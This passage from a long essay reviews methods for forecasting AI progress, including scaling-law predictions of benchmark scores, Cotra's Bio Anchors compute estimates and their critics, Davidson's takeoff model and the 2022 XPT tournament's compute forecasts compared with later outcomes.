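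This helps forecasters only up to a point. People usually want the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong line may not run. The arithmetic that creates the apparent jump also magnifies forecast errors. If the forecast chance of getting each token right is 90% and the true chance is 95%, the predicted score on a ten-token answer is 35% and the actual score is 60%. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar problem with real data. On a word-unscrambling task, partial credit was only loosely related to exact matches, so a good forecast of partial credit would not give a good forecast of exact matches.

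On a multiple-choice test, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% gets the question right if the most probable wrong answer has 35%, and wrong if that answer has 45%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this dependence on wrong answers as the reason such scores are hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, and it made the second step more accurate on average. But scores were so sensitive to small changes in this loss that the complete forecast for MMLU got much worse, missing by nine or ten points instead of less than one.

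Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability models gave to correct answers on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. This probability can rise gradually, but it began to improve only when the models' training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random starting points on an addition task and found that their results clustered into two groups, even on a continuous measure. If a model's group depends partly on chance, a single training run at each size may give a misleading trend.

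So the scoring rule explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reaches the same conclusion and leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

### Direct formulas, fine-tuning and pooled models

Researchers have tried several ways to make scores more predictable. The simplest is to skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method compounds the errors of both steps. Working at Apple, they fitted scores directly to training compute:

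−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

This is nearly the same formula that OpenAI used for HumanEval. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that random guessing counted as zero. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about two points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics problems. In a direct comparison, the formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step versions forecast less accurately even though they often fitted the small models very well.

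These predictions extrapolated only a short way, to models that used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the models in the fit. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, and they note that forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. Bhagia and colleagues had tried a one-step formula too and found it less robust than a two-step one, but their formula had seven free constants instead of two, which made it harder to fit.

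None of this helps with a task on which every existing model is guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, and it lets weaker models do a task they couldn't do from a few examples in the prompt. The more examples the researchers used, the weaker the models in which the ability appeared. They measured this shift for different amounts of data and extrapolated back to a handful of examples to estimate how low a model's loss must fall before it shows the ability without fine-tuning.

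The estimate was close on all four of their tests. For MMLU and grade-school mathematics, they could make it using models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute, but the other two tests required models trained with about half. Snell and colleagues point out that this range is far short of the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast, though OpenAI was extrapolating an ability that its small models already had. They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all the Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They estimated that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody has trained the larger Llama 2 model needed to test this.

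A third approach uses existing models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, though some families got more ability than others from the same compute.

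Pooling many models gives far more data points than one company's small runs, and several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly turned out to follow a smooth S-curve. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of AI agents, which have to carry out tasks in several steps. They fitted their method only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, but the prediction also needed GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, which didn't exist until OpenAI had trained it. To forecast a future model from its compute, they would need to know how efficiently its family turns compute into ability.

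### How far the forecasts reach

The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, so each gap in compute that these methods extrapolated across corresponds to a number of years of growth.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Years of growth at 5× | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | 10,000× | 5.7 | highly accurate |
| Meta, science questions | 3,800× | 5.1 | slightly too low |
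| OpenAI, programming problems | 1,000× | 4.3 | accurate for most groups |
| Bhagia and colleagues, eight tasks | 80–200× | 2.7–3.3 | within about 2 points on four tasks, off by up to 11 on the rest |
| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve tasks | up to 6.7× | 1.2 | off by 2 points on average |
| Snell and colleagues, start of an ability | 2–4× | 0.4–0.9 | close on all four tasks |

(The increase is measured from the largest small run, and for Meta it applies to the first step only.)

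None of these forecasts was made years ahead. The developers trained the small models as part of the same project as the large one, with the same methods and usually the same data. Someone forecasting the scores of a model five years away would have to guess what methods and data its developers will use. Data alone can greatly change the scores. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on ordinary web text instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, their models still improved on general questions but did no better than chance on programming and mathematics. Meta found that a little extra training on suitable problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score in grade-school mathematics by 24%, while the largest model hardly gained.

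A forecast for a fixed recipe still helps the company that owns the recipe decide whether a training run is worth paying for. The company also knows roughly when the run will finish. Outsiders trying to predict a date don't make that decision or know the schedule.

They would also have to decide which score matters. GPT-4 solved 67% of the HumanEval problems. On LeetCode, a website of practice problems for programmers, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Even a perfect forecast of the HumanEval score would have done little to predict how GPT-4 would do on harder problems, let alone how much of a programmer's job it could take over.

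## Bio Anchors: the compute needed to train a transformative AI

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's scores because its small models already solved some of the problems. In 2020 no model could do any of what transformative AI would have to do, so forecasters had no results to extrapolate from. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her estimates on biology instead, as Moravec and Kurzweil had, but she estimated the compute needed to train a mind as well as run one. She gave a range of estimates with a probability for each.

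*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, estimates how much compute it would take to train a single transformative model if researchers had only the methods of 2020 and a few years to work on the problem. A transformative model is one that could raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The report makes six estimates, each anchored to a biological quantity, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much compute. The median date is about 2050.

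### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra expected machine learning to be much less efficient than the brain. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and a colleague's brief survey suggested that human artefacts cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She "somewhat arbitrarily" put the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP.

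The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Tiny animals are so numerous that they dominate the total, so she assumed 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a small worm:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The other four anchors use a formula for training compute:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

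*F* is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds the model must run before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse.

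Three of these are neural-network anchors. They set *F* at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. Typical networks did 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass, and a model working at human speed might make between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second. From this she settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which implies about 3 × 10^14 parameters. A worked example elsewhere in the report uses *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the formula then gives:

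10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

The report's median for this anchor is 10^38. (For shorter horizons the same shortcut gives 7 to 20 times the report's medians, which come from combining whole probability distributions.)

The three neural-network anchors differ only in the horizon, which ranges from 1 second to 17 minutes for the short one, 17 minutes to about 12 days for the medium one, and about 12 days to 32 years for the long one. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer-service calls could probably learn from short stretches of experience, since most replies depend on what the customer has just said. But she thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and GPT-3 was still much less useful than a person after training on the equivalent of 3,000 years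 of reading. Animals' ability to learn evolved through selection over generations that lasted months or years. If training has to do something similar, each example might also have to last that long.

People can get around this by rewarding a model for steps that tend to lead to good results later, as adults reward children for doing homework, or by breaking a long decision into short pieces of reasoning. Cotra tried a simple model of mixed training in which a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

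The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The reasoning is that evolution searched over compact genomes, each of which could produce a large brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly learn to train models in a similar way. She calculated that if they could, training a model to learn a new video game as fast as a person would have cost only a little over $2 million, and nobody had done it.

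### Weights and adjustments

Some of these distributions put substantial probability on amounts of compute that companies had already used. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra argued that if that much compute, or a few orders of magnitude more, could produce a transformative model, some rich company would already have one. She therefore ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values from there up to 10^27, with smaller reductions for larger values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, raising its median to 10^28 FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution.

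She then assigned the weights by judgment, giving the most to the medium horizon because she found it plausible that tricks like those above could shorten a horizon of months to hours or days. She reserved 10% for the possibility that even as much compute as evolution used would not be enough. She saw no reason to raise that to 50%, since AlphaStar had used less computation than all animals' brains together perform in a second and was already much more capable than a jellyfish.

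| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement, 2020 methods | Requirement halves every | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 FLOP | 3.5 years | 10^26 FLOP |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 10^36 |
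| More than any of these | 10% | none given | | |

Later summaries don't always match the report. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander counts five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP.

### From the requirement to 2050

The last two columns of the table show Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected each requirement to fall steadily until it reached a floor, between 100 and 100,000 times lower than in 2020.

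She also forecast how much compute would be available. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly to $1 billion in 2025, when a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, enough for a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years after that until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude, and spending to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

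On these numbers, the price of computation halves ten times by 2050, and a dollar then buys about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Spending has reached its limit by then, which is about $500 billion if the American economy grows 3% a year. The largest affordable run is therefore about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That is more than the final medians of the four lowest anchors, which hold 65% of the weight, and less than those of the other two. The actual probability for 2050 is lower than 65% because each anchor is a wide distribution, and part of it exceeds 2 × 10^32 FLOP even when its median doesn't.

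The full model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs.

### Does biology say anything about AI?

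Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, responded with a long essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, describes the dispute. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection and computer scientists design things so differently that we can't infer how much computation one needs from how much the other used. He also expected somebody to discover a new method long before anyone could afford enough compute to succeed by brute force. He pointed out that people had made estimates like Cotra's before, and predicted that another one would put AGI 30 years away when it was really two years away.

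The report models better methods as a steady yearly gain, but Yudkowsky did not think this could represent the arrival of a new kind of AI. Alexander gives the example of aeroplanes, which nobody could build at any price in 1900 but many people could build in 1920. An engineer in 1900 would not have learned much from a chart showing the cost of flight halving every two years.

Holden Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She had asked when people could afford one particular, rather crude route to transformative AI. If somebody finds a better route first, transformative AI will arrive sooner. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method very useful.

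The evolution anchor provides one such bound. On Cotra's assumptions, a dollar buys at most 10^24 FLOP in 2100 and 1% of American GDP is about $2 trillion, so the largest training run is 2 × 10^36 FLOP. By then, the anchor's median estimate of the compute needed has fallen to 10^36 FLOP. So even someone who thinks researchers can do no better than evolution, with some allowance for progress, should give transformative AI about a 50% chance this century. This conclusion was surprising in 2020, and it doesn't depend on brains and computers working in similar ways.

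But a bound is much less help for deciding whether to expect transformative AI in 2030 or 2050, and people used the report for that. To some extent, Cotra did too. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls that the model's outputs, about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median around 2050, were close to what she believed at the time after considering everything else.

According to Alexander, Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before 2050 but has so far been wrong about the reason. Companies progressed by scaling up deep learning, much as Cotra's framework assumed. The biggest change of method since then has been to let models reason for longer before they answer, and Alexander doesn't think this is the kind of break Yudkowsky meant.

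The choice of anchors also mattered less than the argument about it might suggest. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. But Alexander finds that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. He thinks it is still hard to tell whether Cotra's weights were well judged or lucky.

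### Objections to the growth rates

Other critics focused more on how the report converted the compute requirement into a date. Matthew Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), noted that the combined distribution ran from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, but his main criticism concerned the three forecasts of price, spending and algorithmic progress.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought the report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, since almost any requirement eventually becomes affordable if chips keep getting cheaper. The objection is partly right, because cheaper computation multiplies Cotra's compute budget by 1,000 between 2025 and 2050, and without it the medium-horizon anchor would still be out of reach in 2050. But higher spending contributes a factor of about 500, and better methods contribute up to another 1,000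 for that anchor, so Moore's law supplies only about a third of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions like this one, and that chips now seem likely to keep improving long enough for the forecast to hold.

Nostalgebraist's more useful criticism, made almost in passing, was that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. She had written that of her four main inputs she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and she had based her forecast of it largely on one paper about image recognition. He did praise her openness.

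Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made a related criticism in 2022. He wrote that "the uncertainty from the model is probably too low" because Cotra used a distribution for the compute requirement but fixed values for the price halving time and algorithmic progress. The gap between 4 × 10^26 FLOP and the medium anchor's 3 × 10^34 is about eight orders of magnitude. By the date formula, crossing it takes 20 years if effective compute grows 2.5× a year and eight years if it grows 10× a year. A forecaster unsure which rate was right should therefore have put the probability of a date before 2030 much higher than Cotra's 8%.

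In the forecast's defence, Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions next to her best guess, along with a spreadsheet that let readers try their own numbers. One reader who did, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, remembers changing the inputs to what he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. One critic objected that a model which can give either 2030 or 2050 just reflects its user's intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. If his memory is right, someone who knew the field could have used better inputs to get a much better date from the framework in 2020.

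### Davidson's model: AI that speeds up AI research

By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040. Her report had left out the fact that AI can help researchers build the next AI even if it falls short of transformative. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that included this effect.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson forecasts when AGI will arrive. He defines AGI as AI that could readily do essentially all cognitive tasks, and puts the compute needed to train it with 2022 methods at 10^36 FLOP. He also sets a threshold for AI that could do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value. He guesses that going from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 2.5× a year, that increase would take ten years.

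But growth doesn't stay at 2.5×, because the model contains a loop:

1. Training runs get larger and methods improve, so AI can do a larger share of research tasks.
2. AI labour is added to human labour in chip design and AI research.
3. The extra research makes methods and chips improve faster.
4. Effective compute therefore grows faster, and AI can do a still larger share.

For software, the strength of the loop depends on how much progress a given increase in research effort produces. Davidson assumed that each doubling of effort yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If effort grows 18% a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.18^1.25, or about 1.23, each year. If AI labour doubles the total effort in a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4.

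Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that the model also includes a "wakeup time", when investors realise how valuable AI could be and start paying for much larger training runs. In the model, this happens when AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks.

With Davidson's preferred settings, full automation arrives in about 2040. Alexander estimates that Davidson's additions move the date ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. They can't explain why Cotra's date now looks too late because, as Alexander points out, AI's help with research had barely begun to affect the pace of progress when he wrote in early 2026.

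### Replacing the brain with existing systems

By 2025 AI could do a little of the relevant work, which it couldn't when Cotra made her forecast. An update of Davidson's model that year based its estimate of the training compute needed on what AI could already do, without using biology.

The update starts from the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It puts their training at about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 methods, and the share of AI research tasks they could automate at 2.5%, which is a guess. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Going from 2.5% to 100% takes slightly less, which puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10^36.

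The update also raises the growth of effective compute from 2.5× a year to about 12×, using Epoch AI's measurements. The effects can be separated:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

A second set of calculations in the update allows for growth to slow down as training runs become very expensive. The central scenario still reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035, with a mean of 2030. (The aggressive date has almost passed.)

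This looks more like the method OpenAI used for GPT-4, since it extrapolates from systems that can already do part of the job. But OpenAI could measure its small models' pass rates, whereas nobody has measured what share of AI research o1 could automate. The evidence for the 2.5% estimate is indirect and comes mostly from tests in which AI did about as well on research problems as people given a few hours. The compute is uncertain too, because the sizes of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are guesses based on their prices. If Davidson's gap is spread evenly, a tenfold error in the percentage changes the compute requirement by about three orders of magnitude. At 12× growth a year, that shifts the forecast by nearly three years, which is a serious error for a forecast only five years ahead but small compared with the errors Cotra was dealing with.

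The new requirement is also closer to the Bio Anchors estimates than it seems. If methods became 3× more efficient each year between 2020 and 2022, then 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 methods is equivalent to about 2 × 10^33 with 2020 methods. That is closer than Davidson's 10^36 to both Cotra's medium-horizon median (3 × 10^34) and her genome median (3 × 10^33).

### How the inputs turned out

Alexander bases his retrospective on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI. By Crox's figures, the physical compute used in the largest training runs grows 3.6× a year and algorithms improve 3.0× a year, for a combined 10.7× a year.

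Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6×. This seems to be a mistake, since 3.6× is the measured growth of physical compute alone. Cotra's forecasts for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3× and 2.6×, depending on the anchor, and Davidson's total is 2.5× according to the 2025 update. The forecasts were therefore further off than the retrospective suggests.

| Input | Cotra's forecast | Outcome so far |
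|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | about 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.35× to 1.5× a year |
| Spending after 2025 | 1.4× a year | 3× to 4× a year at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2× to 1.4× a year, up to a limit | about 3× a year |
| Requirement | six anchors, 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP | unknown |

The first row is remarkable. In 2020 the largest runs used around 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra's forecast for five years later was only about 20% below the largest known run of 2025. Alexander credits her with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. She did less well on what came next, because she expected spending to slow down sharply after 2025 and it hasn't yet. (The spending figures for OpenAI and Anthropic cover all their computing, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of a single run.)

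Cotra also left out the growing length of training runs, but the spending figures already reflect it.

Algorithmic progress was the largest error. In orders of magnitude, it accounts for a little over half of the gap between the growth she forecast and the growth Crox reports, and slower spending accounts for most of the rest. She started from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, a halving every 16 months, and from a survey of six other fields that a colleague summarised as a halving every 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened these times, which moved the estimate in the wrong direction. She reasoned, sensibly, that researchers could optimise directly for a benchmark like ImageNet but not for a transformative task that no model could do yet, and that such a task might need progress on several separate problems at once.

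The rate was only part of the problem, because Cotra also limited how far methods could improve. For the medium-horizon anchor the limit was a factor of 1,000. At 3× a year, methods would use that up in a little over six years and then stop improving. The effect shows up when her inputs for this anchor are corrected one at a time:

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the medium-horizon median becomes affordable |
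|---|---|
| None | about 2044 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3× a year, limit kept | about 2044 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3× a year, limit removed | about 2032 |
| Also fivefold yearly growth in physical compute after 2025 | about 2030 |

(The calculation treats the limit as a hard stop. If progress levelled off gradually, the second row would come out somewhat earlier than the first.)

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change the forecast, because Cotra's slower rate would also reach the limit on that progress by 2040, before anybody could afford the training run. A reader who tried faster rates in the spreadsheet without changing the limits could reasonably have concluded that algorithmic progress didn't matter much. Alexander says that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations, which is right only if the correction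 includes the limit.

He also says that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. But in the 2025 update, faster growth alone brings the date only to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement accounts for the other six years. So an accurate growth rate would have fixed most of Cotra's error, but correcting Davidson's model also required a better estimate of the compute needed.

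Bio Anchors gives mixed evidence on whether specialist work makes these forecasts more accurate. Open Philanthropy put a great deal of effort into estimating the compute requirement, including Carlsmith's separate report on the brain, but the estimate is still uncertain by more than ten orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress got the least attention of any input and hurt the forecast's accuracy the most. More work on it might well have helped, and some of that work would have been easy. Hernandez and Brown's rate for translation, about 4× a year, would have been a better guide to language models than their AlexNet figure. But little other evidence was available in 2020, and later estimates for language models still disagree widely.

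### What can be said about the requirement

Nobody can check the estimate of required compute until somebody trains a transformative model, but the low anchors can become less credible before then. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods if algorithms improved 3× a year for five years. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, yet economic growth has not risen to 30% a year. If algorithms improved 10× a year, as Ho now guesses, the equivalent is 5 × 10^31 FLOP, which also exceeds the median of the short-horizon anchor.

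Alexander rules out the short horizon for a different reason, but his argument confuses the length of the tasks AI can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience it takes to judge a change during training. He argues that AI can already do many tasks that take people hours, so a horizon of seconds evidently isn't enough for AGI. But Cotra thought that skills learned over short stretches might carry over to long tasks. If models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now work for hours, that is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

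This disagreement now affects the forecast date less than it used to. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Training compute would take about 18 years to grow by that much at the rate Cotra expected, and about seven years at the rate Crox reports.

Even after transformative AI arrives, it might be unclear which anchor was closest. Suppose a company trains such a model in 2030 with 10^29 FLOP. Comparing that with Bio Anchors requires estimating how much compute the same training would have taken with 2020 methods. If methods became 3× more efficient each year, it would have taken 6 × 10^33 FLOP, which is close to the genome anchor. If they became 10× more efficient each year, it would have taken 10^39 FLOP, which is more than the long-horizon anchor.

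## The 2022 forecasting tournament: specialists and generalists on the same compute questions

Cotra chose most of the inputs to Bio Anchors herself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger group some of the same questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with proven records of predicting events on other subjects) and 89 were experts on catastrophic risks, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They argued in writing within teams, and the Institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Comparing the two groups is the closest thing to a direct test of whether specialist knowledge improves compute forecasts.

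Three of the 172 questions matched inputs to Bio Anchors. They asked about the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run, and how much less compute an image network would need to match AlexNet. No question asked how much compute a transformative AI would need. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, set the superforecasters' answers beside Cotra's:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' 90% range |
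|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 (3.8 × 10^18 in her 2022 revision) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $10 to $70 million |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

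The questions don't match perfectly, because the superforecasters predicted the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra's 2022 figure allowed for big companies paying a third to a half of that. She had also switched to a newer chip, which did two to three times as much computation per dollar, and assumed that developers used half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Those three changes explain her nearly tenfold revision.

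### From the tournament's inputs to a date

Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet but kept Cotra's compute requirements. The fast row below uses the end of each range that makes AI arrive sooner, and the slow row uses the other end.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
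| Superforecasters, fast | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, slow | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Most of the difference comes from spending. If the largest run costs $35 million in 2024 and the cost doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050. On Cotra's inputs, it would have hit her limit of roughly $500 billion by then. Computation is also more expensive on the superforecasters' numbers. Together, these differences reduce the largest run in 2050 from 2 × 10^32 FLOP to about 2 × 10^28. Of Cotra's six anchors, only the lifetime anchor has a median as low as 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

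The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this made little difference to the results. Hadshar also tried a rate 1.7 times slower, assuming that methods improve more slowly for a general task than for ImageNet, and the results barely changed. Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress probably explain why the rate matters so little, because at either rate the medium-horizon anchor reaches or nearly reaches its limit by 2050.

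The experts' inputs gave similar results, except at the fast end, where they produced a 51% chance by 2050. The gap between experts and superforecasters was wider in another model, which Epoch AI released in 2023. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that model's median as 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'.

Neither group believed dates like these. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and experts gave 16%. Both groups gave lower chances, 3% and 10%, to this happening by 2100. That is inconsistent, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so neither set of numbers can be treated as a carefully worked-out view.

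### Why the spending forecasts were so low

The teams wrote down their reasons, and Hadshar quotes many of them. One team thought training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another noted that if the rapid growth of earlier years had continued, the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or expected a shortage of text to keep models small.

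By Epoch AI's later estimate, OpenAI had spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 by August 2022, so the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low when they gave it. OpenAI had kept that spending secret, but the hardware facts they missed were public. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, mostly from an outdated Wikipedia article, and had predicted worse prices than existing chips had already achieved.

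In *Language models surprised us* (2023), Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted that both experts and superforecasters expected the largest run of 2030 to cost only about $100 to $180 million. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter on the post, found in the tournament's report that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs by a smaller amount. On this question, talking to generalists seems to have made the experts less accurate. This was not typical of the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much on the main question of existential risk.

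### The compute forecasts against the outcome

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data and shows the cost of the most expensive training run rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, which would put it at $400 to $500 million. If that run was Grok 4, the largest Epoch AI knows of, a dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP. Both numbers are rough. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a growth rate in spending equivalent to 2.8× a year, and Epoch AI's more recent figure is 3.5×.

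The first three rows below carry the tournament's 2024 forecasts forward one year at the forecasters' own growth rates.

| | Outcome | Cotra | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run, 2025 | $400–500 million | 2× too high | 12× too low | 7× too low |
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 | about 10^18 | 3× too low (2020), 3× too high (2022) | 1.3× too low | – |
| FLOP in the largest run, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.25× too low (2020), 8× too high (2022) | 16× too low | – |
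| Yearly growth in spending | 2.8× to 3.5× | 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.06× to 1.2× |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.2× | – |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | about 3× | 1.2× to 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.4× to 1.7× |

Cotra's 2020 forecast of the largest run was accurate partly because two errors cancelled. She expected developers to spend about twice as much as they did and to get about a third as much computation per dollar as they did. When she updated the hardware figure in 2022, her implied forecast for the largest run became less accurate.

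The superforecasters were the most accurate on the level of hardware prices, which is odd given the faulty data, but this result depends on the measure. Hadshar compared the same forecasts with an Epoch AI estimate in 2023 and found that Cotra's revised figure was closer and that the true value was already outside the superforecasters' range. A real training run has to pay for energy as well as chips, and never uses its chips at full speed, so a dollar buys less computation than one would calculate from chip prices alone.

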